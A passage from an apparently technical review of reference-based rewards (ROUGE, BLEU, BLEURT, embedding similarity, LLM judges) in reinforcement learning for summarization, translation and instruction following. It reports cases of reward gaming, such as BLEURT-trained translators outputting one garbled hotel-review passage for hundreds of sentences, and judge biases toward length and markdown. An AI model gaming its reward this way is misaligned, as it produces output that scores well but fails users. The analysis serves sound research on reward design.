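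They also trained a summarizer in which one network selected sentences from the article and another rewrote them. Reinforcement learning updated only the selecting network, so it could not make the rewriting network's sentences less fluent. The rewriting network had supervised training only. They compared a ROUGE-L reward with a reward model that was trained on the human ratings and saw no reference. The ROUGE-L reward led to a higher ROUGE-L score, 38.5 against 37.5. But when three people rated summaries of 20 articles on a scale from 1 to 3, the summaries from the ROUGE-L reward averaged 1.75 and those from the learned reward averaged 2.20.

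Six of the 20 summaries from the ROUGE run contained redundant sentences, compared with two from the other run. The ROUGE-trained summarizer wrote about 1.2 times as much as the references. Böhm and colleagues stopped the other summarizer at the same relative length, so length is unlikely to explain the difference in ratings. The sample is small, but it suggests that a ROUGE reward can lower quality even when the sentences stay intact. As before, the references mostly lacked the faults that the reward encouraged.

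### Translation with BLEU rewards

In translation, the results were less dramatic and harder to classify. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, refined their models with a reward called GLEU. It counts sequences of one to four words that match the reference, computes precision and recall, and takes the lower of the two, so an output loses reward for being too short or too long. They compared each sampled translation's reward with the average over 15 samples and kept a supervised term in the objective.

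For English to French, this raised the BLEU score of a single model from 38.95 to 39.92. For English to German, the score fell from 24.67 to 24.60, although it rose by about 0.4 on the development set. Human raters compared French translations of 500 sentences by combinations of eight models, on a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

| English to French | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
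| After reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translation | – | 4.82 |

Wu and colleagues offered three possible reasons why the raters saw no improvement: the sample was small, a gain of 0.81 BLEU may be too slight for people to notice, and BLEU may not match what people value in a translation. They left reinforcement learning out of their later experiments on Google's production data because they doubted it improved anything except BLEU.

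Wu and colleagues' result looks more like reference mimicry than any other early result. The reward favoured overlap, the translations moved closer to the references in wording, and human ratings did not improve. They also did not report any broken or repetitive text. But the evidence is weak, because the change in wording was small and nobody examined whether the extra matches came from imitating the translators' habits or from slightly better word choices.

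Some of the gain came from better translation. Before reinforcement learning, the English-to-French model scored 30.3 BLEU on the development set with plain decoding, and adjustments that favoured longer and more complete translations raised this to 31.4. After reinforcement learning, it scored 32.0 with plain decoding, and the same adjustments added at most 0.2. Wu and colleagues inferred that the model had learned to avoid leaving out parts of the source or translating too much. Avoiding these errors brings a translation closer to the reference in length, but it also makes the translation more accurate.

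### Whether the reward caused the gains

Three years later, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, questioned whether such gains came from the reward. They trained a German-to-English system with REINFORCE on a BLEU reward, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a constant reward of 1 for every output, which contained no information about the references, the score rose to 30.72.

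Their explanation was that training made the model's probability distributions more peaked. A model mostly samples tokens to which it already assigns high probability. If every sample earns a positive reward, most updates make those tokens even more likely, whether or not they are the best choice. Choshen and colleagues expected this sharpening alone to raise BLEU.

They also ran simulations in which a model chose one token from a vocabulary of 30,715. The best token earned a reward of 2, the ten tokens that were initially most probable earned 1, and all others earned nothing. REINFORCE made the best token the most probable within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. In the real translation system, when the reference's token was not already the most probable, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time. These results suggest that training could change which of several similarly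 probable words ranked first, but would rarely teach the model reference wording to which it had initially given a low probability.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied with experiments in two settings. In the first, they trained on data that the model had already seen in supervised training. This gained at most about 0.5 BLEU, and a constant reward gained almost nothing. In the second, they adapted a model trained on one collection of translations, WMT15, to another, IWSLT14. Its BLEU score on IWSLT14 started at 20.35. A constant reward left the score unchanged, the best version of REINFORCE raised it to 24.86, and minimum risk training raised it to 27.08.

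Minimum risk training works on a set of candidate translations y₁ to y_n for each source sentence. It rescales their probabilities P to sum to 1 within the set and maximizes the average reward under the rescaled probabilities Q. The gradient is

$$\alpha \sum_i Q_i \, (r_i - \bar{r}) \, \nabla \log P(y_i), \qquad Q_i = \frac{P(y_i)^\alpha}{\sum_j P(y_j)^\alpha}, \qquad \bar{r} = \sum_i Q_i r_i$$

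Here α controls how evenly the candidates are weighted. As in GRPO, candidates with below-average rewards become less probable, but the rewards are not divided by their standard deviation. Kiegeland and Kreutzer found that allowing negative updates contributed greatly to successful adaptation. For example, subtracting a running average from the reward in REINFORCE added almost 2 BLEU points.

Their results show that a policy's outputs can become much closer to a set of references when it learns only from scores. It is less clear what the policy learned, because a BLEU gain in a new domain can come from better translation, from copying the new references' phrasing, or from both, and the experiments had no independent check to separate them. The exchange also shows why a control run with a constant reward is useful. If overlap with the references rises just as much in the control, the reward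 did not cause the increase.

### Learned metrics

By then, researchers had begun to replace word counts with neural networks that predict translation quality. BLEURT, a version of BERT tuned on human quality ratings, scores a translation against a reference. Like BERTScore, it can credit a paraphrase, so a model trained on it gains less by copying the reference's words.

*Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) used BLEURT to train systems that translated German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese into English. For each source sentence, the model generated ten candidates and was trained to prefer the one with the highest BLEURT score to the one with the lowest. BLEURT scores rose by more than 10% on all four data sets, while BLEU tended to fall. This is nearly the reverse of mimicry, since the new translations shared fewer words with the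 references, yet human raters tended to find that they preserved more of the meaning and left less out.

BLEURT did not always work so well as a reward. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied minimum risk training with several metrics to six translation directions. From English to German, training on BLEURT raised the BLEURT score by 15% while BLEU fell to zero. The model translated 689 of the 3,003 test sentences as the same garbled passage praising a hotel's location and helpful staff, and another 386 as a nearly identical passage.

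The passage earned a high BLEURT score whatever the reference was, including 0.87 against "123" and 0.90 against the single letter "a". Yan and colleagues traced the passage to the many hotel reviews in the training data, which made such sentences easy for the model to produce, and suggested that the same data had influenced BLEURT. BARTScore, a metric based on the probability another language model assigns to a text, had a similar weakness. A German-to-English translation model trained on it produced long repetitions of "Mallorca!"

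These outputs are closest to the empty answers that exploit judges checking for a match with the reference, where the same string earns the reward on every prompt. They cannot be mimicry, because they ignore the reference, and they do not game word overlap, because they share no words with it.

The difference from Shu and colleagues' results seems to depend partly on the target language. Shu and colleagues translated only into English, and in that direction Yan and colleagues also found that BLEURT training left the other metrics stable or improved them. The collapses occurred in translation from English into German and Chinese.

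COMET and UniTE, two other learned metrics, caused no collapse. Training an English-to-German model on COMET lowered BLEU by 15% but raised UniTE scores by about 10%. Yan and colleagues read this as a shift towards translations that keep the reference's meaning in different words. But the two metrics build on the same language model, so their agreement is weak evidence of better translation. Yan and colleagues made training on BLEURT more robust by combining it with other metrics or by adding a supervised loss on the reference translations, much as Paulus and colleagues had done for ROUGE.

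## Overlap rewards applied to current language models

Current language models write fluent text on almost any subject before reinforcement learning begins, unlike the small single-task models of the early experiments. They therefore rarely sample the broken sentences that ROUGE rewarded in those experiments. Two experiments from 2025 trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO to test whether overlap is a usable reward for current models, and their results conflict.

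### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

Chang and colleagues first measured how often BLEU agrees with people. They took about 900 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two chatbots' answers, and had other language models write references. With five references per prompt, BLEU gave the user's chosen answer the higher score 74.2% of the time, close to the 76.7% of a reward model with 8 billion parameters. The very crude rule of always picking the longer answer matched the user's choice 65.1% of the time, nine points less than BLEU.

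Part of the agreement arises because facts and formats are expressed in words, so overlap scores capture them too. One user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The answer with the higher BLEU score used the same labels for the two languages as the reference and the same figure of 6.1 billion.

To choose the training prompts, they ran each starting model on the pool of 50,000 prompts and kept the 5,000 on which its answers had the lowest BLEU scores. The table gives averages over four general instruction-following benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

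| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| GRPO, BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

The random reward is a control, like the constant reward in Choshen and colleagues' translation experiment. It barely helped the larger Qwen model and harmed the smaller one, so the gains in the BLEU runs came from the BLEU reward. With the same number of steps, SFT on the same references did about as well as GRPO on BLEU, or better (last row).

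Since an LLM judge produced all these scores, Chang and colleagues also checked the 7-billion-parameter models with VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into claims and searches the web for support. Its score combines the number of supported claims with their share of all claims.

| Questions | BLEU reward | Reward model | SFT, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 89.0 | 87.0 | 81.6 |
| AskHistorians | 54.2 | 50.5 | 51.4 |
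| FreshQA | 60.5 | 60.7 | 45.0 |

This is good evidence against the worry that a BLEU reward makes a model sound informed while it makes more factual errors. It is weaker evidence that the answers are right, because VeriScore does not check whether a response answers the question. When asked the age of the oldest living person, the BLEU-trained model gave a wrong birth date for Kane Tanaka and wrongly described her as still alive. Most of the response's 19 claims still passed, including the claim that she had lived through the First World War.

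Two co-authors, who had not seen any outputs before, compared the BLEU-trained model with the one trained on the reward model, using 120 prompts. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer better or tied in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. If more than 5% of the second annotator's judgements were ties, that annotator preferred the other model's answer more often than the BLEU-trained model's. The two agreed only moderately on the 63 pairs where both had a preference, with a kappa of 0.34 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). It is fair, but imprecise, to say that the BLEU-trained model was about as good as the other.

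Nobody measured whether the trained model's answers had moved towards the references in style, but their formatting gives a hint. The BLEU-trained model used markdown in 71% of its answers, compared with 48% for the SFT model and 91% for the model trained with the reward model. If the SFT model's formatting is a rough guide to that of the references, BLEU kept the policy closer to the references than the reward model did, though the policy still used markdown more often than they do.

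### Where the BLEU reward failed

In a larger sample of 18,219 Chatbot Arena comparisons, BLEU agreed poorly with users on mathematics and reasoning, probably because equivalent expressions can share few symbols. The training pool consisted mostly of writing tasks, so the benchmark gains provide little evidence about mathematics.

Long references caused a plainer failure. Chang and colleagues repeated the 7-billion-parameter run on the 1,000 hardest prompts with references from different sources.

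| Source of references | Average length in tokens | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| Original mixture | – | 45.3 |
| o4-mini | 400 | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 300 | 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 400 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 670 | 34.6 |

Gemini was the highest-ranked of these models on Chatbot Arena, yet training on its references left the average unchanged at 34.3, probably because of BLEU's brevity penalty. When the reference is 670 tokens long, the penalty multiplies the score of a 200-token answer by e^(1 − 670/200), or 0.10, and that of a 400-token answer by 0.51. Going from 200 to 400 tokens therefore raises BLEU about fivefold at the same precision, which outweighs any difference in content. The policy could write at most 512 tokens in training, so it could never avoid the penalty.

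Individual scores also changed, even though the average did not. The score on WildBench, a set of real user requests, rose from 51.8 to 61.8, while the score on the first version of ArenaHard fell from 16.2 to 10.1. A policy that had mainly learned to write longer answers, which would be mimicry of length, might produce this pattern. But Chang and colleagues gave no answer lengths for this run, so this explanation is a guess.

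The choice of prompts mattered nearly as much. Training on 1,000 random prompts gave 40.7, and training on the 1,000 easiest gave 33.4, slightly worse than no training. Prompts counted as easy if the starting model's answers already overlapped well with the references. On these prompts, GRPO may have had little left to reward except wording, as happens in groups where every answer is correct. But prompts with short, fixed answers would also count as easy, and the model may learn less from them.

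### ROUGE-L and BERTScore with noisier references

Li and colleagues started from Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, already trained to follow instructions. Their 29,536 training prompts came from three collections: ELI5, Alpaca and LongForm. The references in ELI5 are replies from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, wrote the references in Alpaca. The references in LongForm are passages from web pages and other documents, and a language model wrote an instruction to match each passage.

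GPT-4 rated the trained models' answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage that received at least 4.

| Training | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 53.2 |
| GRPO, ROUGE-L | 8.8 | 40.7 |
| GRPO, BERTScore | 6.5 | 47.9 |
| GRPO, PrefBERT | 65.4 | 70.7 |
| GRPO, reward model without references | 65.7 | 71.6 |
| SFT | 14.6 | 14.1 |

Li and colleagues proposed PrefBERT as a reward. This 150-million-parameter network, trained on 19,000 rated examples, takes the reference and the answer together as input and predicts a quality rating.

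For the larger model, human ratings showed no sign of the harm indicated by GPT-4's judgments. Four of the authors rated answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They gave a rating of at least 4 to 41.7% of the answers from the ROUGE-L model and 41.5% of those from the BERTScore model, against 37.8% for the starting model. A gap of four points is within chance for a sample of this size. The SFT model stayed at the bottom with 13.4%. The model trained without references fell to 31.7%, and its answers averaged 710 words, against 194 for the starting model. GPT-4 evidently gave more credit for length than the human raters did. Nobody rated the 1.5-billion-parameter models by hand, so the only evidence of their collapse is GPT-4's judgments.

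GPT-4 rated each answer against the reference, which was included in its prompt. Any bias toward answers that resemble the reference should have raised the scores of the models trained on overlap rewards, so their low scores are hard to explain as successful mimicry.

The published samples, all from 3-billion-parameter models, are fluent. When asked to categorize machine learning, natural language processing and robotics, the ROUGE-L model defined each one but never sorted them. The answer is poor, but the model probably did not learn it from references, since Qwen2.5-72B gave a similar list of definitions with no extra training. When writing about the Tesla Model 3, the ROUGE-L model produced dense paragraphs and mentioned some safety features twice. These outputs are generic, but they are not incoherent like those from the early ROUGE experiments.

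ROUGE-L training moved the answers' surface statistics slightly towards those of the references. The share of answers using markdown fell from 28.9% to 21.9%, compared with 16.0% after SFT. Average answer length fell from 194 words to 182, close to the references' 185. Repeated word pairs rose from 4.7% to 8.6%, about the SFT model's level. These changes are compatible with weak mimicry of plain, unformatted prose, but they are far from enough to show it. The SFT model imitated its references much more clearly. Asked why scientists see the Big Bang as a singular event, it began "We don't know" and continued in the style of a casual forum reply.

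Li and colleagues suggest that ROUGE-L and BERTScore gave too weak a signal, because the average rewards rose by only 0.05 and 0.25, respectively, during training. But GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, so the signal was more likely uninformative than weak.

### Why the results differ

The SFT results suggest that the references explain the difference, since SFT uses no reward. SFT raised the score of Chang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model from 34.3 to 45.8, but cut the share of good answers from Li and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model from 53.2% to 14.1%. The 3-billion-parameter model's share fell more on the Reddit questions, from 66.0% to 2.5%, than on Alpaca, from 63.6% to 36.6%. Training with ROUGE-L also hurt the smaller model more on Reddit questions, where its share fell from 49.2% to 5.7%, than on Alpaca, where it fell from 47.4% to 17.9%.

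Poor references cannot be the only cause, because the models trained with PrefBERT used the same references and improved, according to both GPT-4 and the human raters. The PrefBERT model used markdown in 81% of its answers, so PrefBERT clearly did not reward answers for looking like Reddit replies. Poor references seem to do harm when the reward depends on how closely an answer resembles them.

The starting models differed at least as much. Chang and colleagues used Qwen models that had not been trained as assistants. In one sample, such a model answered a request for news headlines with a programming exercise about fruit baskets, partly in Korean. Almost any training towards a sensible reference would improve on that. The official assistant version of the same 7-billion-parameter model scored 51.2 on their benchmarks, higher than any model they trained, and they did not test whether BLEU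 could improve it. Li and colleagues started with assistant models of that sort, so training them to resemble a reference could help much less and do more harm.

Model size probably matters too. With ROUGE-L, the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 30 points and the 3-billion-parameter model lost 12.5. With BLEU, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen gained 3.7 points and the 7-billion-parameter one gained 10.3. But size alone does not explain why scores fell with ROUGE-L and rose with BLEU, because both sets of results include a 3-billion-parameter model.

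The evidence on training length is limited. Li and colleagues scored about 118,000 rollouts per run, and Chang and colleagues scored 40,000. In the BLEU experiments, increasing the number of prompts from 1,000 to 5,000 lowered the average from 45.3 to 44.6 with BLEU as the reward and raised it from 44.1 to 45.9 with the reward model. Perhaps the model learns what it can from BLEU fairly early and mimicry becomes more likely after that, but differences this small between single runs can't establish that.

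The choice of metric matters less than one might expect. Chang and colleagues also trained on BERTScore, with five references per prompt, and reached 44.2. BERTScore has no brevity penalty, so BLEU's brevity penalty does not explain why their runs succeeded.

GPT-4 and the human raters disagreed about whether overlap training had harmed the 3-billion-parameter model at all, so part of the conflict may come from GPT-4's bias toward longer and more elaborate answers. The references and the starting models look like the main causes. Training an assistant model on BLEU with Chang and colleagues' references would separate their effects.

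### Rewards from embedding similarity

Some newer rewards turn the answer and the reference into one vector each and take the cosine similarity between them, whereas BERTScore compares the two texts token by token.

Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to explain its answers to questions from Italian medical-school entrance exams, with tutors' explanations as references. The embeddings of any two explanations were fairly similar, so they subtracted a baseline:

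$$R_{\text{sim}} = 4\left[\cos(v_y, v_{y^*}) - \cos(v_y, \bar{v})\right]$$

Here v_y is the vector of the model's explanation, v_{y*} is the vector of the reference, and v̄ is the average vector of a random sample from the data. The subtraction was meant to spread the rewards over a useful range, but it should also discourage some mimicry, because an explanation that merely sounds like a typical tutor raises both terms and much of the gain cancels.

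The model also received a separate reward of 1 for the right exam answer, which protected correctness. Accuracy on a set of reasoning questions was about 58% whether the explanation reward was embedding similarity or ROUGE-L. Three LLM judges then compared the explanations. The model trained with the embedding reward had an Elo rating of 1554, compared with 1507 for the ROUGE-L model and 1467 for the baseline. On the usual Elo scale, the embedding model's 47-point lead over the ROUGE-L model means winning about 57% of comparisons. Adding ROUGE-L to the embedding reward lowered the rating to 1542. ROUGE-L was the weaker reward but did no visible harm in this experiment. Pappone and colleagues caution that a policy could still game the embedding reward.

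Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, used a similar reward to teach a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model Tibetan. The reward is zero for cosine similarities s up to a threshold τ and (s − τ)/(1 − τ) above it. Because a multilingual encoder can give a text a high similarity even when it mixes two languages, they added a reward for writing in a single script. When they dropped this check from a run that combined BLEU with embedding similarity, the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese, and its final similarity was 0.23, compared with 0.62 with the check. Training seems to have broken down, since a successful exploit would have raised similarity.

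Their comparison with SFT is more relevant to mimicry. In translation, the SFT model had higher BLEU than the GRPO model (0.60 against 0.45), and GPT-5.2 preferred its output in 59.2% of comparisons, against 33.5% for the GRPO model. In headline writing, the SFT model again overlapped more with the references, but GPT-5.2 preferred the GRPO model by 51.2% to 35.1%. Closeness to the reference therefore tracked quality as judged by GPT-5.2 in translation, where the source text largely determines the answer, but not in headline writing, where many different headlines would be acceptable.

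### Translation training on reference-based metrics

The clearest recent candidate for reference mimicry comes from translation. Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, trained Qwen2.5 base models with GRPO on 13,130 sentence pairs, without a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They used BLEU as the reward, or COMETKiwi, a learned metric that sees only the source and the translation, or the sum of the two. XCOMET, a learned metric that does see the reference, played no part in any reward. These are the 7-billion-parameter model's scores from Chinese to English:

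| Reward | BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 18.23 | 68.27 | 84.99 |
| BLEU | 23.56 | 65.35 | 82.12 |
| COMETKiwi | 16.62 | 71.66 | 86.07 |
| Both | 23.98 | 70.81 | 86.17 |

When BLEU was the only reward, the wording of the translations moved closer to the references, but both quality estimates fell by almost three points. Feng and colleagues describe the style that BLEU encourages as literal, which is consistent with the translationese that Freitag and colleagues discuss in professional references.

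In English-to-Chinese translation, training on BLEU raised BLEU by nine points but raised COMETKiwi and XCOMET by only 1.2 and 0.4. Training on COMETKiwi raised those two metrics by 8.7 and 9.5, so the model had plenty of room to improve. Here too, the outputs came to resemble the references more without a matching gain in quality. The 3-billion-parameter model is a counterexample, since BLEU training improved its Chinese-to-English translations on all three metrics. No people rated any of these outputs, so the evidence about quality comes from two learned metrics, which may undervalue literal translations that readers would accept.

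Training on the combined reward produced higher BLEU scores than training on BLEU alone, in both translation directions and at both model sizes. Some of the wording that a policy shares with the references evidently comes from better translation, which a reward for meaning helps produce.

Systems from 2026 keep overlap as one of several reward terms. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) adds 0.05 times BLEU to a learned reward model's score to provide a stable signal about wording. BLEU still has substantial weight despite the small coefficient, because it is measured from 0 to 100 while the reward model's scores mostly fall between −3 and 3. A difference of 20 BLEU points between two rollouts changes the reward as much as a one-point difference in the reward model's score.

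*TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026) describes translation models trained with a combination of five rewards. Only ChrF, which measures character overlap, used references. Gemini wrote 128 candidates for each reference, and a learned metric picked the best. Professional translators marked errors in the output for ten language pairs. The 27-billion-parameter model made fewer or milder errors than its predecessor in seven pairs, matched it in the two with German as the target, and did worse from Japanese to English, where it mistranslated more names. Translation can therefore improve when overlap is a minor part of the reward, but the training also included supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and nobody isolated the effect of ChrF.

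Rewards that don't use a reference have other problems. In *MO-GRPO* (2025), Llama models meant to translate into Chinese often wrote in another language, because this satisfied one of the two reward functions. *Mending the Holes* (2026) adds checks on the output language and on word-by-word correspondence with the source, to stop policies from exploiting metrics that estimate quality without a reference.

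A reward that doesn't use references can still bring a policy's outputs closer to them. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a translation model with a judge that ranks the rollouts in each group against one another and sees the source text but no references. The policy's BLEURT score against human references rose by an average of 7.5 points over the SFT model it started from, across seven language pairs. Such a run gives a baseline for measuring mimicry because it shows how much closer a policy gets to the references when it isn't rewarded for closeness.

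## Whether LLM judges favour answers that resemble the reference

Overlap metrics favour answers that resemble the reference because they count only shared words. An LLM judge can recognize that two differently worded answers mean the same thing, but it may still give more credit to the one that looks more like the reference. Researchers can test this on fixed answers, before any training, but very few have done so while keeping correctness constant. Most of the evidence comes from the wording of judge prompts, how often judges agree with people, and experiments on related biases.

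### What the prompts ask for

Some of the preference for answers that resemble the reference comes from the judge's instructions. Shi and colleagues compared RefEval with a baseline prompt that has no reference but otherwise shares most of its text. Both include instructions to check that an answer follows the user's instruction precisely, to penalize factual errors and to prefer brief answers unless the user wants an explanation. RefEval adds instructions that cover fact-checking but also favour closeness to the reference and discourage extra content.

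Suppose two answers about lowering blood pressure are both accurate, and one adds a point about salt that the reference leaves out. Under the baseline prompt, the judge might reward the addition as useful or penalise it as wordy. RefEval gives the judge another reason to mark it down. If the reference had mentioned salt, RefEval's instructions would favour the longer answer.

Under RefMatch, the judge picks the answer more similar to the reference, but the rules exclude the crudest kinds of similarity. An answer with unrelated information or the wrong number of items does not count as a match, however many words it shares with the reference. Shared words and formatting do not count either if the answer fails to do what the user asked. The judge must also work out which aspects of the reference are essential for the instruction. When both answers satisfy the instruction, however, these rules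 exclude little, and a judge that follows RefMatch faithfully will choose whichever of two equally correct answers is closer to the reference.

### When closeness stands in for quality

Asking a judge to consider similarity to the reference can still make it more accurate. Shi and colleagues tested their prompts on 1,385 pairs of answers from five datasets in which people had marked the better answer. The tasks included following instructions, multi-turn chat and summarization. GPT-4o wrote the references, and each judge saw every pair in both orders. The table gives the average percentage of pairs on which the judge agreed with the human annotators.

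| Judge | No reference | RefMatch | RefEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models with up to 9 billion parameters | 70.5 | 74.6 | 77.1 |
| All 11 open models | 73.7 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| The two largest open models | 82.3 | 82.7 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.8 | 84.6 | 87.6 |

RefMatch, which has a judge choose the answer closer to a reference, raised the small judges' accuracy by four points, made almost no difference to the largest open judges and made GPT-4o less accurate. With a good reference, this method works whenever the better answer is also the closer one, so it helps a judge that would make more mistakes by assessing the answers itself. GPT-4o made fewer mistakes when it assessed the answers itself. It had also written the references, so they gave it little information that it could not have worked out without them. RefEval, which kept the criteria other than closeness to the reference, raised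 GPT-4o's accuracy slightly.

The shortcut also depends on a good reference. With RefEval and references from GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B agreed with people on 85.6% of pairs across four of the datasets. With references from Tulu-2-7B, a much weaker model, it agreed on 83.4%, barely more than the 83.2% with no reference.

Shi and colleagues also tested better references by having an expert rewrite 23 of those GPT-4o had written for a set of 319 difficult pairs. The expert did not see the answers being compared. GPT-4o's accuracy with RefMatch then rose from 84.2% to 85.9%, just above the 85.4% it reached without a reference. But the researchers had picked those 23 from cases that GPT-4o had judged wrongly with its own references, so the rewrites had more room to raise accuracy than to lower it.

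In that difficult set, the worse answer has attractive features, such as an engaging tone or better formatting, but departs from the instruction. RefMatch raised the 11 open judges' average accuracy on this set from 67.8% to 74.1%, so these judges respond at least partly to content when they look for similarity. RefMatch's rules about satisfying the instruction may have contributed to the gain.

RefEval scored 5.4 points higher than its baseline. Two older prompts, which included a reference but gave less guidance on how to use it, scored only 1.7 and 2.3 points higher than their versions without one. RefEval introduced several instructions together, so the results do not show how much the instruction about closeness to the reference contributed.

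GRPO usually needs a separate score for each rollout, which pairwise comparisons do not directly provide. Shi and colleagues therefore also had judges rate single answers from 1 to 5, and counted the higher-rated answer in each pair as the judge's choice. Giving the judges a reference raised their accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6% for the open models, and from 80.0% to 81.7% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on average.

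References help judges most when a task has one right answer. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with experts on texts that averaged more than 9,000 tokens. The judges had to decide whether a long piece of reasoning reached the correct final answer in one task, and assess quality in the others. Each cell gives percentage accuracy without a reference, then with one.

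| Judge | Final answers | Research reports | Survey structure | Survey content | Systematic reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 53.2 → 82.9 | 42.8 → 48.1 | 70.7 → 82.1 | 72.4 → 73.2 | 53.9 → 51.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9 → 82.3 | 35.5 → 50.9 | 41.9 → 30.9 | 32.9 → 22.8 | 41.1 → 44.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.8 → 89.2 | 44.3 → 40.7 | 70.7 → 79.7 | 78.5 → 74.0 | 46.1 → 47.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 61.7 → 82.3 | 50.7 → 50.9 | 69.1 → 81.3 | 75.2 → 61.8 | 50.6 → 44.4 |

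With a reference, every judge improved at checking final answers, by 11 to 30 points. The other results are mixed. For scientific surveys, a reference helped three of the four judges assess structure, but accuracy on content fell for three and barely rose for the fourth. Perhaps the judges compared each survey's outline with the reference's, which would be a reasonable way to judge organization but a poor way to judge content. The surveys cover only 41 topics, so these differences are uncertain.

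None of these accuracies measures how a judge would choose between two equally good answers. If a judge favours answers that resemble the reference, its choice still counts as correct whenever the better answer is also the closer one.

### Tests that keep correctness fixed

A direct test would reword an answer without changing its facts and check whether a reference-guided judge lowers the score. Few such tests exist, and the closest one used judges from 2024. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) started from GPT-4-Turbo's answers to 500 prompts and collected 516 altered versions that deserved the same score as the originals. Some were paraphrases by Gemini 1.5 Pro that were meant to keep every fact, and people checked a sample of these. Others were edits by GPT-4-Turbo that were meant to damage the answer but that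 human reviewers considered harmless.

The researchers also made versions with real faults, such as a wrong name or number. A judge then scored each altered version, using the original answer as the reference. The table shows the percentage of each kind that received a perfect score.

| Judge | Harmless changes | Factual errors | Worse writing | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 63 | 11 | 26 | 4 |
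| Prometheus 2 | 38 | 62 | 51 | 12 |
| Llama-3-70B | 13 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically as a judge, gave perfect scores more often to versions with factual errors than to versions with harmless changes. Of the judges' results, these look most like a preference for resemblance, because replacing one name leaves most of the reference's wording intact, while a paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the facts. The comparison is rough because the factual errors and the harmless changes came from different sets of prompts. GPT-4-Turbo did better, giving perfect scores more often to the harmless versions, although it still withheld them from 37% of those versions.

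Llama-3-70B rarely gave a perfect score. Doddapaneni and colleagues read some of its judgements, found that it marked down even very good answers when it had a reference, and worried that it relied too much on the reference. They did not report how the judges scored an exact copy of the reference. If Llama-3-70B gave exact copies a perfect score 95% of the time, its 13% would be strong evidence that it prefers the reference's wording, but if that figure were 15%, it would just be a strict judge.

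The paraphrases may also have been slightly worse than the originals, since people checked only some of them. Scoring both versions against a paraphrased reference as well as the original one, as in the rewritten-reference test, would address both problems. No published experiment appears to have done this with a current judge, so it is unknown how strongly today's judges favour resemblance to the reference when answers are equally correct, beyond what they are prompted to do.

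Another experiment, in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), kept the facts in each answer the same while changing how confident it sounded. It added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" or "I am confident that" to 2,000 answers to factual questions, and people checked that the edited answers read naturally. The judge saw the question, the answer and a short list of accepted answers, and checked for a match to decide whether the answer was correct.

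Judging against a reference, Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers in their plain form, 90.1% with a confident phrase and 47.8% with an uncertain one. For Llama-3-70B, the figures were 94.8%, 94.4% and 91.8%. Human judges judged by correctness and ignored the phrases. So a reference does not stop a weak judge from reacting to phrasing, even when the judge only has to check for a match. This differs from favouring answers that resemble the reference, because the references were names and dates such as "1930s", which have no tone for an answer to share.

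A judge's preference for certain formatting could easily make a policy appear to mimic its references. In *Judging the Judges*, four of five judges strongly preferred markdown to plain prose with identical content. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. A policy trained with such a judge on references full of headings and lists could pick up that formatting because the judge prefers markdown regardless of the reference.

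References can also shift a judge's scores for reasons unrelated to resemblance. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that the score attached to a reference answer in the prompt substantially affected the judge's scores. Changing the order of the scoring rubric or the labels for the scores generally had less effect. If the attached score raised the scores of all rollouts in a group equally, GRPO's advantages would stay the same. The effect would matter for mimicry only if it were larger for answers closer to the reference.

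### Overlap with human summaries

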